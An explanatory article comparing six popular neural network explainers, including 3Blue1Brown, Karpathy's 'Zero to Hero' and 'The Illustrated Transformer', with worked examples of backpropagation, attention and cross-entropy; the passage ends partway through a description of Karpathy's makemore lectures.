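# 3Blue1Brown's neural network series compared with other popular deep learning explainers

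## The six explainers and the ideas they teach

Deep learning explainers are free video series, courses and illustrated articles that teach how neural networks work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes from examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, and its best-known products are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of the most popular explainers is the neural network series on 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel about mathematics. Five others teach many of the same topics: Andrej Karpathy's video course "Neural Networks: Zero to Hero", Jay Alammar's article "The Illustrated Transformer", the YouTube channels StatQuest and Welch Labs, and Chris Olah's blog. All six teach a fairly small set of ideas, most of which fit into two worked examples.

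### One neuron, worked by hand

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* introduces a neuron as "a thing that holds a number", called its activation. To calculate it, the network multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to one linear step.

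The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Sanderson's example network reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 input neurons, followed by two middle layers of 16 and an output layer of 10. That makes 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 parameters. These are too many to set sensibly by hand, so the computer finds good values by training.

Training is easiest to follow with a single neuron. A neuron with one input, 2, a weight of 0.5 and no bias outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which a ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A simple version is the squared error, so if the right answer was 3, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.

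Now nudge the weight up to 0.51. The output becomes 1.02 and the loss falls to about 3.92. A rise of 0.01 in the weight cut the loss by about 0.08, which is a rate of roughly −8. The exact rate, for a vanishingly small nudge, is the gradient. Sanderson (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, derives it with the chain rule, the rule of calculus that multiplies rates of change along a chain of dependencies:

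gradient = input × slope of the nonlinear function × 2(output − target)

gradient = 2 × 1 × 2(1 − 3) = −8

The first factor makes a weight matter more when its incoming activation is large. The last factor makes the gradient larger when the output is badly wrong.

Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the gradient times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The output is then 2.6, and the loss drops from 4 to 0.16. A second step lowers the loss to about 0.006. Too large a step size can raise the loss instead. At 0.3, the first step would have raised the weight to 2.9 and the loss from 4 to 7.84.

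Backpropagation extends this to networks with many layers. Put another neuron in front of the first one, with an input of 1 and a weight of 2, so that its output is the 2 that the later neuron received. The earlier weight affects the loss only by way of the later neuron, so its gradient is a product of three rates:

- The loss changes at a rate of −4 as the final output changes, since 2(1 − 3) = −4.
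- The final output changes at a rate of 0.5 as the middle activation changes, because 0.5 is the weight between them.
- The middle activation changes at a rate of 1 as the earlier weight changes, because 1 is the input.

Multiplying these gives −2. The computer has already calculated the −4 for the later weight's gradient and can reuse it. Backpropagation does this through the whole network, working back from the loss one layer at a time. In a real network, a neuron usually feeds several others, and its effects along all those paths add up. The computer also averages the gradients over many training examples. Otherwise, as Sanderson points out, the general case mostly just needs more indices.

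Welch Labs' *The F=ma of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits backpropagation to Paul Werbos, who discovered it as a Harvard graduate student in the early 1970s. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky rejected it at first, arguing that it couldn't learn anything difficult.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A language model first turns text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sanderson (2024), in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, shows "cleverest" breaking into "cle", "ve" and "rest". The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. GPT-3, the OpenAI model Sanderson uses for his figures, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and 12,288 numbers in each embedding. During training, words with similar meanings tend to end up with similar vectors.

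The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The type of network that does this is the transformer. Its main difficulty is context. The lookup gives "mole" the same embedding whether the text is about an animal or a patch of skin, so something later in the network has to bring in the surrounding words. This is the job of attention, a step that lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. The standard formula is:

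softmax(QK^T/√d_k)V

Q, K and V stand for queries, keys and values. The model computes them by multiplying each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, one for each. A query describes what kind of information would help to update a token, a key describes what kind of information a token offers, and a value is the information itself. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson, 2024) uses the running example "a fluffy blue creature", where the query from "creature" matches the keys from the two adjectives. Sanderson warns that the example is made up and that real attention steps are much harder to interpret.

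The score for how well a query matches a key is their dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. QK^T is the grid of all these scores. The d_k in the formula is the length of a key. *The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018) describes a model with keys of length 64, so that model divides every score by √64, or 8.

If we ignore the other words and "creature" scores 16 against "fluffy" and 8 against "blue", dividing by 8 gives 2 and 1. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the update for "creature" is 0.73 times the value from "fluffy" plus 0.27 times the value from "blue". Without the division by 8, "fluffy" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Alammar says the scores are divided to keep the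 gradients more stable.

Alammar and Sanderson compute the same attention scores with transposed formulas. Alammar writes each token as a row of a matrix, which gives QK^T, while Sanderson writes each token as a column, which gives K^TQ.

A transformer runs many attention calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices. GPT-3 has 96 of these "heads" in each of its 96 layers. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention steps. They are plain layered networks, much like the digit reader, and process each token's vector separately. Popular accounts cover them less, but MLPs hold about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (Sanderson, 2024, *How might LLMs store facts*).

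The explainers describe different versions of the transformer. Alammar describes the original translation model, in which one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the source sentence and another (the decoder) generates the translation. Sanderson and Karpathy teach the decoder-only model used in GPT, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. To enforce this during training, the model sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of 0.

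Language models also need a different loss, because the right answer is a token. They use cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 gives about 0.11. In 3Blue1Brown's *Reinventing Entropy*, Sanderson remarks that this takes one line of code and says that his planned video about cross-entropy had grown into a series of three.

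### Who made them, and for whom

The authors have different backgrounds. Sanderson says in *About* that he studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford, then made lessons for the teaching site Khan Academy. He animates his videos with Manim, a Python library he wrote. Josh Starmer teaches statistics, data science and machine learning on StatQuest. In *The Quest of StatQuest!*, a talk about the channel, Starmer (2023) says he read online that people remember more when they read and hear the same words at once, but adds that he doesn't know whether it's true.

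Karpathy and Olah came to teaching from AI research. Global Nerdy's *Watch these videos if you want to learn about neural networks*, a programmer's guide from early 2023, describes Karpathy as a co-founder of OpenAI and Tesla's former director of AI. Olah, who has no undergraduate degree, talks about founding Distill, a journal for unusually clear explanations of existing results, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. Alammar is a director at the language model company Cohere, according to AbeBooks' *Jay Alammar*, and has since written illustrated books on language models and AI agents with Maarten Grootendorst.

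Stephen Welch, who runs Welch Labs, made an early series called *Neural Networks Demystified*, which Class Central lists in seven parts. His newer videos go further into theory. One explains why deep networks can learn complicated patterns with fewer neurons than shallow ones, according to the Japanese study notes *なぜディープラーニングは驚くほどうまくいくのか* (2025).

| Explainer and author | First date and later additions | Medium and running time | Mathematics and programming assumed | Last topic reached |
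|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown: Grant Sanderson, formerly at Khan Academy | October 2017; cross-entropy lesson in July 2026 | Video, with written versions; about 2 hours for chapters 1 to 6 | Mathematics 1 to 3 out of 5, programming 0, in Global Nerdy's rating of the 2017 videos | Cross-entropy |
| Welch Labs: Stephen Welch, video maker | First series out by 2017; new series in 2025 | Video; seven short parts in the first series | Some calculus | Overfitting in the first series; the advantages of depth in the second |
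| Chris Olah's blog: AI researcher, founder of Distill | April 2014 or earlier; later entries link to Distill and Transformer Circuits | Illustrated essays | Varies by essay; linear algebra and calculus help | Research on the inner workings of trained networks |
| "The Illustrated Transformer": Jay Alammar, Cohere | 2018; video in 2020, animated course in 2025 | One long illustrated article | Vectors and matrices; no programming | How a trained model chooses its output words |
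| StatQuest: Josh Starmer, statistics teacher | August 2020; still growing in January 2023 | Video; 20 videos, 5 h 28 min by Global Nerdy's count | Mathematics 0 to 3 out of 5; programming only in the last three videos | Networks in PyTorch, as of January 2023 |
| "Zero to Hero": Andrej Karpathy, formerly at OpenAI and Tesla | August 2022; tokenizer lecture added after January 2023 | Video with code; eight lectures, 14 h 32 min | Solid Python, basic calculus and statistics | The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens |

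The figure for StatQuest's running time is nearly four years old, so it's best read as a minimum. Karpathy's syllabus still ends with "ongoing". Reliable audience figures are scarce, but the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Attention in transformers, visually explained* (2024), which links to the attention video, that 3Blue1Brown had more than 6 million subscribers by April 2024.

3Blue1Brown's chapter numbers can be confusing. The *Neural Networks* lesson list has five chapters from 2017, but only four videos came out that year, and the first transformer video is also "chapter 5".

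These approaches differ on two questions, the first being whether watching produces understanding. Sanderson ends his backpropagation lesson by noting that a software library will normally handle the implementation. He mainly wants viewers to learn how to trace the effect of one variable on another. Karpathy has learners work out the gradients of a two-layer network by hand, without PyTorch's automatic method, because he thinks this is how they learn to debug a network. Global Nerdy is closer to Karpathy's view and tells readers that the real benefit of all these videos comes from doing the exercises.

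The second question is how much depth a newcomer needs. In his first transformer chapter, Sanderson mostly pretends that tokens are whole words, which keeps the examples readable, and a casual viewer loses very little. Karpathy spends 2 hours and 13 minutes building a tokenizer, and argues that it causes a lot of the odd behaviour of language models. That is useful to know for anyone who plans to build or study these models, but it's a long time to spend on splitting up text for someone who just wants a rough idea of what a chatbot does.

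## Explaining with pictures: 3Blue1Brown, Welch Labs and Chris Olah

Pretending that tokens are whole words fits Sanderson's advice to other people who want to explain mathematics: "Concrete before abstract." Experts can apply a general framework to particular cases, but beginners don't have the framework yet, so a teacher has to build it up from examples. The lesson should open with the key exercise. He also tells people to put definitions at the end, never at the start, because the best order for teaching ideas is often very different from their logical order.

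He recommends always asking what picture could help, but accepts that some topics don't suit one. He has seen many people misuse software like Manim by moving equations around the screen for no reason. He thinks every movement should have a purpose and illustrate the same point as the narration, since otherwise the two compete for the viewer's attention.

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) write the total effort of communicating an idea as a + bN, where a is the author's effort in explaining it, b is each reader's effort in understanding it, and N is the number of readers. With a large audience, it is worth raising a to lower b. An author who spends an extra 100 hours on an article and saves each of 100,000 readers six minutes has saved them 10,000 hours altogether. That audience is realistic, since Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers.

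Olah and Carter add that a good explanation usually takes more than polish. It often needs new notation, abstractions or pictures, and finding them can take as much effort as the original discovery. They call what builds up when nobody does this work "research debt". The arithmetic would justify well-written code just as well as a picture, though, and it holds only if readers who finish sooner have understood as much.

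### The digit reader

In the first chapter of the 3Blue1Brown series, Sanderson asks why a network that recognizes digits should have layers before he shows the arithmetic. A 9 is a loop on top of a line, and a loop is made of several short edges. So perhaps the first middle layer detects edges, the second combines them into loops and lines, and the output layer combines those into digits. He chose two middle layers to suit this explanation, and 16 neurons in each because that number fit on the screen.

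He then works out what weights and bias an edge detector would need. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for each of three pixels in a row, and −0.5 for each of the six pixels directly above and below them. If only the row is bright, the total is 3. If all nine pixels are bright, the total is 3 − 3 = 0, so the neuron responds to a thin edge but not to a solid blob. A negative bias raises the total the neuron needs to become active. By this point the viewer knows what weights and biases are for, and the formula is a short way of writing down the calculation.

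The story is false. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, Sanderson examines the network after training. It classifies about 96% of new images correctly, and some changes to the middle layers can raise that to 98%. But the weights leading into the first middle layer look "almost random", with a few loose blobs and no edges. When he feeds in an image of random noise, the network confidently classifies it as a 5.

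Sanderson blames the narrow training. Every training image showed a centred digit, and the loss never rewarded the network for giving uncertain answers. The training also made no use of which pixels are next to each other. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, this kind of network would learn just as well, although no human could read the digits.

Sanderson defends the edges-and-loops story as a starting point. That seems fair, since he presented it as a hope from the beginning and promised to check it, but someone who watches only the first chapter could easily remember it as fact. The story is also closer to the truth for convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole image. Olah and his colleagues later found neurons in these networks that respond to edges and curves, with later neurons building on earlier ones. The 2017 chapters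 mention convolutional networks but don't teach them.

The backpropagation lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *What is backpropagation really doing?*, begins with "a complete disregard for notation", because the notation was what confused Sanderson most when he learned the subject. He takes a single image of a 2, for which the output neuron for "2" has an activation of only 0.2. There are three ways to raise it:

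- Raise the neuron's bias.
- Raise its weights, especially those attached to bright neurons in the previous layer.
- Change the activations in the previous layer, in proportion to the weights that connect them.

The computer can't set those activations directly, but it can work out which changes would help, add up the changes needed for all ten output neurons, and repeat this one layer further back. Training on only this image would produce a network that classifies every image as a 2, so the adjustments are averaged over many examples. A separate video covers the calculus, and Wellesley College's *Introduction to Neural Nets* makes that video optional.

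In *Introduction to neural networks*, Marie-Hélène Burle corrects one small mistake in the lesson. Sanderson uses "stochastic gradient descent" to mean updating the weights after each batch of, say, 100 examples. Burle points out that this is called mini-batch gradient descent, and that the stochastic version uses one example at a time. Many practitioners use the term as loosely as Sanderson does, so the mistake is unlikely to cause problems.

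### Inside GPT-3

The 2024 chapters use invented examples more openly. In one, adjectives update the word "creature", which helps viewers picture what the query and key matrices might do. Sanderson says "Who knows" about what the same query matrix would do to words that aren't nouns.

He balances the invented behaviour with real measurements. Over three chapters he counts all of GPT-3's parameters, starting with the embeddings in Sanderson's first transformer lesson:

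| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 12,288 × 50,257 | 0.6 billion |
| Attention | 4 matrices of 12,288 × 128, in 96 heads in each of 96 layers | 58.0 billion |
| MLPs | 2 matrices of 12,288 × 49,152, in each of 96 layers | 116.0 billion |
| Unembedding, which gives every possible next token a score | 12,288 × 50,257 | 0.6 billion |
| Total | | 175.2 billion |

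The count leaves out biases and a few other small items. It is mainly useful for checking that the explanation hasn't skipped a large part of the model, but it also explains an odd design choice. Each head has a query matrix, a key matrix and two thin matrices that together replace a single square value matrix. The square matrix would need 12,288 × 12,288 numbers, or about 151 million, which is 24 times as many as the head's four matrices combined.

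For MLPs, the example is the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Sanderson chose it because Google DeepMind researchers had used the same kind of fact in 2023, when they found signs that models store facts in their MLPs. He assumes that the model has one direction for the first name Michael, another for the surname Jordan and a third for basketball, all nearly perpendicular. He also assumes that an earlier attention step has already brought both names into one vector. The MLP then works as follows:

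1. One row of the first matrix is the Michael direction plus the Jordan direction. Its dot product with the vector is 2 for Michael Jordan, but at most 1 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan.
2. A bias of −1 turns these into 1 and at most 0.
3. After the ReLU, the neuron is active only when both names are present.
4. The second matrix multiplies the neuron's activation by the basketball direction, and the model adds the result to the original vector.

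It's a very good example of why a network needs a nonlinear step. Without the ReLU, either name alone would produce part of the basketball signal. The arithmetic is the same as in a real MLP, but Sanderson made up the meaning of the row. He says so afterwards, explaining that the evidence suggests single neurons very rarely stand for one clean feature like this.

A likely reason is superposition. A 100-dimensional space can fit only 100 directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but each feature would be spread over many neurons, so looking at one neuron at a time wouldn't reveal it.

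### A wrong plot and a missing chapter

To demonstrate this in the video, Sanderson wrote a short Python program that took 10,000 random vectors with 100 dimensions and nudged them to become more perpendicular to each other. His plot appeared to show every pair at an angle between 89 and 91 degrees, but this was wrong, and the written version of the lesson now carries a correction. Some pairs had ended up pointing in almost the same or opposite directions. The program had barely penalised these pairs, and they were hard to see at the edges of the plot.

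The error was large. A limit named after the mathematician Lloyd Welch allows at most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions if every pair has to be within one degree of perpendicular. A plot could hide this because if 10,000 vectors pile up along 100 perpendicular lines, with 100 on each, 99% of the pairs are at exactly 90 degrees and only 1% are parallel. Printing the largest dot product would have exposed the problem.

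The general point still holds with a looser tolerance. Sanderson quotes a viewer, Nick Yoder, who calculated that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can fit well over 40 billion directions if the angle between them can be as small as 85 degrees. With the original one-degree tolerance, Yoder found that nothing interesting happens below about 250,000 dimensions. The calculation shows how much room there is, but researchers still have to look inside real models to find out how they use it.

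Sanderson ended the same chapter by promising another on training. It would cover the loss function for language models, fine-tuning with human feedback (in which people's ratings of answers help to train the model) and scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more data and computing power. The 2026 series, "Compression is Intelligence", grew out of the loss function topic.

Its first part is about how far English text can be compressed. According to Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950*, Sanderson tells how Shannon, the founder of information theory, had his wife Betty repeatedly guess the next letter in a book. From this he estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character. Computers often store a character in eight bits, which leaves a lot of room for compression. Better guesses allow shorter files because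 a compressor can give the likely letters the shortest codes.

In the second part, *But what is Cross-Entropy?*, Sanderson (2026) asks how many bits it takes to compress data when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If a language has three letters, with A making up half of all text and B and C a quarter each, the best code uses 1 bit for A and 2 bits each for B and C, because a letter's ideal code length is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. This code averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits per letter. Someone who wrongly believes that B is the common letter will give B the short code and need 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75 bits per letter. This second average is the cross-entropy, and it is 0.25 bits higher because the estimated probabilities were wrong.

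Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the loss that language models use, and the compression example makes its formula look much less arbitrary. But so far the lessons have focused only on the loss function, not on fine-tuning or scaling laws. A viewer who finishes the first two parts knows what a language model's training minimises, but not how a company turns the trained model into a chatbot.

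### Welch Labs

Welch Labs fills part of this gap with a 2024 video on scaling laws, *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*. The channel's earlier series, *Neural Networks Demystified* (2014), is much closer to code. Stephen Welch builds a network in Python as he explains it, using it to predict a student's test score from hours of sleep and study. The network has two inputs, three middle neurons and one output, connected by nine weights.

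In one episode of that series, Welch checks his backpropagation code by nudging each weight slightly, measuring how the loss changes and comparing this with the calculated gradient. A wrong formula can still lower the loss for a while, so the comparison can catch mistakes even when the network seems to be learning. The same habit would have been useful for Sanderson's vectors.

The newer videos rely more on animation and history. One of them, *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*, is now part of the 3Blue1Brown series as a guest video by Welch Labs, and Sanderson lists it right after the lesson on cross-entropy. It explains diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to images, and a network learns to predict the added noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little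 of the noise it predicts.

An image has too many dimensions to draw, so Welch demonstrates the process on points that form a spiral in a plane. He draws the network's prediction at each location as an arrow, and viewers watch scattered points follow the arrows back to the spiral. Unlike the example with adjectives and nouns, this one uses a real network doing a small version of the real task. But nobody can check by eye whether a model with millions of dimensions behaves the same way.

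### Chris Olah

Olah's blog posts also use very small examples, but he usually proves something about them. *Calculus on Computational Graphs* (Olah, 2015) explains backpropagation without a neural network. It starts with e = (a + b)(b + 1), where a = 2 and b = 1. Olah calls the two bracketed sums c and d, so c = 3, d = 2 and e = 6, and draws each quantity as a dot with arrows to whatever depends on it.

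Each arrow gets a rate of change. Raising c by a small amount raises e by d times as much, or 2, and raising d raises e by c times as much, or 3. As with the two neurons earlier, the rates along each path multiply and the paths add up:

effect of a on e = 1 × 2 = 2

effect of b on e = 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5

The second sum has two terms because b appears in both brackets. Setting b to 1.01 confirms the result, since e becomes 3.01 × 2.01, or about 6.05.

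Adding up paths one by one soon becomes impractical. If three arrows lead from X to Y and three more from Y to Z, there are nine paths from X to Z. Ten such stages have 59,049 paths but only 30 arrows. Backpropagation starts at the output and merges the paths at every dot, so it uses each arrow only once. Working forwards from an input also uses each arrow once, but gives the effect of only that input. For the digit reader, working forwards would take 13,002 passes to find what backpropagation finds in one backward pass.

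Olah gives the clearest explanation of any of the visual explainers of why backpropagation goes backwards. He calls his treatment "very abstract" and sends readers to Michael Nielsen's online textbook for one closer to neural networks. Sanderson's image of a 2 is probably an easier place to start, and Olah's graph makes more sense to someone who already knows what the gradients are for.

An earlier post, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014), proves a limit on what some networks can do. Its example is a disc of red points with a ring of blue points around it. A network has to move the points until a straight line can separate the colours. If each layer has two neurons and uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, it can stretch, turn and squash the plane but not tear or fold it. The blue ring therefore still surrounds the red disc after any number of layers, and no straight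 line can separate them. A layer could flatten the whole plane onto a line, but then some red and blue points would land in the same place.

The network Olah trained on this problem got stuck at about 80% accuracy. A third neuron makes the problem easy by adding a dimension, so the network can lift the disc out of the ring and separate the two with a flat sheet. The picture is almost the whole proof. But the proof doesn't cover ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into 0 and so can map different points to the same point.

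Olah hoped that topology, the study of what survives stretching, would also explain large networks, but it mostly didn't. In a Hacker News discussion, *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), he wrote that he hadn't "gotten that much traction out of it" after a decade of trying. Although the topological picture had a proof behind it, he had more success understanding real models with the idea that concepts correspond to directions inside a network, and with "circuits", which are groups of connected concepts. Sanderson's made-up basketball example also treats concepts as directions.

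Olah's explanatory writing and his research gradually became the same work. He started Distill with Carter and others in 2017, partly because people who wanted to write good explanations had no career path, and the journal later published his team's first work on circuits in image networks. He then co-founded Anthropic, where his team moved on to language models and published a detailed study of superposition in 2022. Sanderson ends his chapter on MLPs by sending viewers to Anthropic's posts on superposition. Distill went on indefinite hiatus in 2021, when its volunteer editors said they were burnt out. *Research Debt* had described roughly the same problem four years earlier.

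## Explaining with worked steps and code: Jay Alammar, StatQuest and Andrej Karpathy

Olah and Carter wanted authors to work harder so that readers wouldn't have to. Karpathy believes nearly the opposite, that learners should do most of the work because that's how they find out what they haven't understood. Alammar and Starmer fall somewhere in between. Alammar's readers follow a calculation, StatQuest's viewers watch every sum and later see some code, and Karpathy's students build the whole network.

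### Alammar's diagrams

"The Illustrated Transformer" has a picture for almost every step and centres on a worked calculation. Alammar takes the words "Thinking Machines" and updates the vector for "Thinking". Its query scores 112 against its own key and 96 against the key for "Machines". Dividing by 8 gives 14 and 12, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

Readers can check the division and the softmax with a calculator, but not the two scores, because the diagrams show the vectors as rows of coloured boxes without numbers.

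Alammar's numbers can also illustrate why the division keeps the gradients stable. With two words, the rate at which a weight changes as its score changes is the product of the two weights, here 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. Without the division, "Machines" would get a weight of about 0.0000001 and the rate would be about as small, so training could barely adjust the scores.

Attention also ignores word order, since a sum comes out the same in any order. The transformer therefore adds to each embedding a vector that depends on the word's position. Alammar's picture of these vectors puts all the sine values before the cosine values. In 2020 he added a note that the original paper alternates them. Either layout works, but code based on the picture would have produced different vectors from the paper's.

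His other main example shows how a trained model processes the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." When the model processes "it", one attention head focuses mostly on "the animal" and another on "tired". This is better evidence than Sanderson's invented example about adjectives, although Alammar admits that the picture gets harder to interpret once he draws all the heads.

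The same picture could mislead someone who wants to understand ChatGPT. A decoder-only model couldn't use "tired" when processing "it", because "tired" comes later in the sentence. Alammar's example works because the encoder of a translation model processes the whole source sentence at once. His article also explains how the decoder takes its keys and values from the encoder, a step that GPT doesn't have.

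*The Illustrated GPT-2* (Alammar, 2019) covers the decoder-only transformer. Alammar uses a sentence about a robot that must obey "the orders given it", in which "it" refers to the robot. When processing "it", the model puts 50% of its attention on "robot", 30% on "a" and 19% on "it". He compares a query to a sticky note with a topic written on it, keys to the labels on folders in a filing cabinet, and values to the folders' contents. The model blends the contents of several folders instead of taking out just one.

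Alammar writes in that article that the model scores future tokens as 0, which is true only after softmax. If a future token scored 0 before softmax and the only other token scored 2, the future token would still get 12% of the weight. His later diagram correctly shows minus infinity or a huge negative number instead.

GPT-2 also saves the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Many later changes to transformers aim to reduce the memory this takes. A model of GPT-3's shape stores about 2.4 million numbers per token, or 4.7 megabytes at two bytes each. If all 96 heads in a layer shared one set of keys and values, this would fall to about 49 kilobytes. In *How Transformer LLMs Work*, Alammar and Grootendorst cover this method and a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. They also cover mixture of experts, which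 replaces one large MLP with several and sends each token to only a few of them.

That course lasts 1 hour 44 minutes, and two of its 13 lessons include code. Learners explore existing models in a software library rather than build one. In *Hands-on Large Language Models*, Grootendorst says the pair's book has almost 300 custom images and free code. Its third chapter updates the original article, but Durrett (2026) still expects students to be fairly comfortable with the original before starting his university course on language models.

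### StatQuest's small sums

Starmer's early StatQuest lessons use a network small enough to write out in full. It predicts whether a dose of medicine will work, based on three examples. A low dose (0) and a high dose (1) fail, and a medium dose (0.5) works. The network has one input, two middle neurons and one output, so it has four weights and three biases.

To introduce backpropagation, Starmer pretends that six of these seven numbers are already right and sets the last one, the output's bias, to 0. The outputs for the three doses are then about −2.6, −1.6 and −2.6, when they should be 0, 1 and 0. Each is about 2.61 too low, so the squared errors add up to 20.4 and the gradient is −2 × 3 × 2.61, or −15.7. With a step size of 0.1, the bias rises to 1.57. The next step takes it to 2.19, and it eventually settles at 2.61.

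On a graph, this bias moves the whole curve up without changing its shape, so viewers can see what each step does. This example is unusually easy because each step closes 60% of the remaining gap. Real training changes every parameter at once, and a change to one affects the best value for the others. Starmer deals with this gradually by letting more of the seven numbers vary in later lessons.

Code comes late on the channel, and Global Nerdy advises viewers to be comfortable with object-oriented programming by then. Starmer's 2025 course on attention introduces code sooner. It follows 11 minutes of matrix arithmetic with 8 minutes of coding the same calculation in PyTorch, then does this again for masked attention, in which a token can't use later ones. The longest lesson, at 14 minutes, explains the difference between masked and ordinary attention, which is likely to confuse readers of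 "The Illustrated Transformer".

The coding lessons in Starmer's *Attention in Transformers* take only 17 minutes altogether. Learners finish with working attention code, but the outline has no lesson on training a model. Starmer also published an illustrated guide to neural networks in 2025 that combines his worked examples with PyTorch.

### Karpathy's argument for building

A mistake in a neural network often produces no error message. Suppose a neuron uses tanh, the S-shaped function from Olah's topology post, and its output is 0.99. The slope there is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, so only about 2% of the gradient passes back through the neuron to earlier layers. If most neurons are like this, the program runs normally but the network hardly learns. Someone who knows backpropagation only as a library command has little chance of guessing the cause. One of Karpathy's lectures shows how to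 find such problems by inspecting the activations and gradients.

Karpathy argues more broadly that people can feel they understand something while missing many small details, and that writing the code forces them to notice. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said, "If I can't build it, I don't understand it," a line he credited to the physicist Richard Feynman. He suggests keeping the finished program on one screen and writing your own on another, looking at the original but not copying and pasting from it.

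Karpathy also wants teachers to present a problem before its solution and let students guess. This resembles Sanderson's "concrete before abstract", but Karpathy's students have to write their answer in code, which they can run to see whether it works.

In February 2024 Karpathy complained about videos that look educational but are entertainment. In the post, reproduced in eBiz Facts' *The Mental Equivalent of Sweating* (2024), he wrote that learning should feel like a serious session at the gym. One blogger concluded, in *A.Karpathy Has Spoken* (2024), that people should stop watching two-hour machine learning videos and read books. That advice would rule out most of Karpathy's own course, so it is probably more useful to distinguish videos by what the viewer does while watching.

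Karpathy isn't entirely consistent about this. In the 2024 post he wrote that learning isn't supposed to be fun, but he told Patel that it feels good when the material is neither too easy nor too hard. He has also advised people to summarise everything they learn in their own words, yet in the interview he told them to skip the blog posts and slides and write code. He doesn't think everyone needs to program, though, and keeps a separate set of videos for a general audience, including a long introduction to how models like ChatGPT work.

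### Micrograd

The course starts with micrograd, a program of about 100 lines that does backpropagation. Olah's example, e = (a + b)(b + 1) with a = 2 and b = 1, is enough to show how the program works. It wraps each number in an object called a Value. As the walk-through *micrograd* explains, a Value holds its number, a record of the Values that produced it, a gradient that starts at 0, and a rule for passing gradients back.

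1. The program calculates c = a + b = 3, d = b + 1 = 2 and e = c × d = 6, and records the inputs to each.
2. It sorts the Values so that each one comes after its inputs, then works through the list in reverse. It sets the gradient of e to 1.
3. For a product, each input's gradient grows by the other input times the result's gradient. So c gets 2 and d gets 3.
4. A sum passes its gradient back unchanged. So c passes 2 to both a and b, and d passes 3 to b.
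5. The gradient of a is 2, and b's is 2 + 3 = 5.

The sorting matters because c has to receive its gradient before passing it on. If the program handled c first, it would pass back 0.

The rule for multiplication takes two lines of Python:

`self.grad += other.data * out.grad`

`other.grad += self.data * out.grad`

The `+=` means "add to what is already there". With a plain `=`, the second contribution to b would replace the first, and the answer would be 2 or 3 instead of 5. Karpathy leaves this bug in his code at first, so viewers see a wrong gradient before he fixes it. Because the gradients accumulate, the program has to reset them before each new training step. Otherwise b would start the next step with the old 5 and end with 10.

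Karpathy says these 100 lines are all anyone needs to understand how networks train, and everything else is efficiency. Windows on Theory's *Yet another backpropagation tutorial* (2020) supports this claim. It copies a few dozen lines from Karpathy and trains networks without any mathematical library, though slowly. But efficiency is a large part of the subject. Sanderson's digit reader needs 12,960 multiplications to process one image. Micrograd would create a separate object for each, while PyTorch does them all in three matrix multiplications.

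Someone who only wants to use networks has a good reason to skip the micrograd lecture, which some people think is a strange place to start. In a Hacker News discussion of the course, one commenter pointed out that most PyTorch users never need to know how it finds gradients, just as most programmers never need to know how a compiler works. That argument is weaker for anyone who has to work out why a network isn't learning.

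### From names to Shakespeare

The next lectures build makemore, which invents names one letter at a time. The first version is a table that counts how often each letter follows another. With 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name, it has 27 × 27 = 729 entries. Karpathy then trains a very simple network on the same task, and it reaches almost the same loss as the table. Learners can see that gradient descent has found what they had already worked out by counting.

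The obvious improvement is to look at three previous letters, but a table would then need 27⁴, or 531,441, entries. The data has only about 32,000 names, so most entries would be empty. The MLP solves this problem with embeddings, which let it apply what it learned from one group of letters to similar ones.

Karpathy also teaches a quick check of a network's starting loss. Before training, the network should give each of the 27 symbols an equal chance, for a loss of −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. His network's loss starts at about 27 because it gives high probabilities to wrong symbols, and smaller starting weights fix this.

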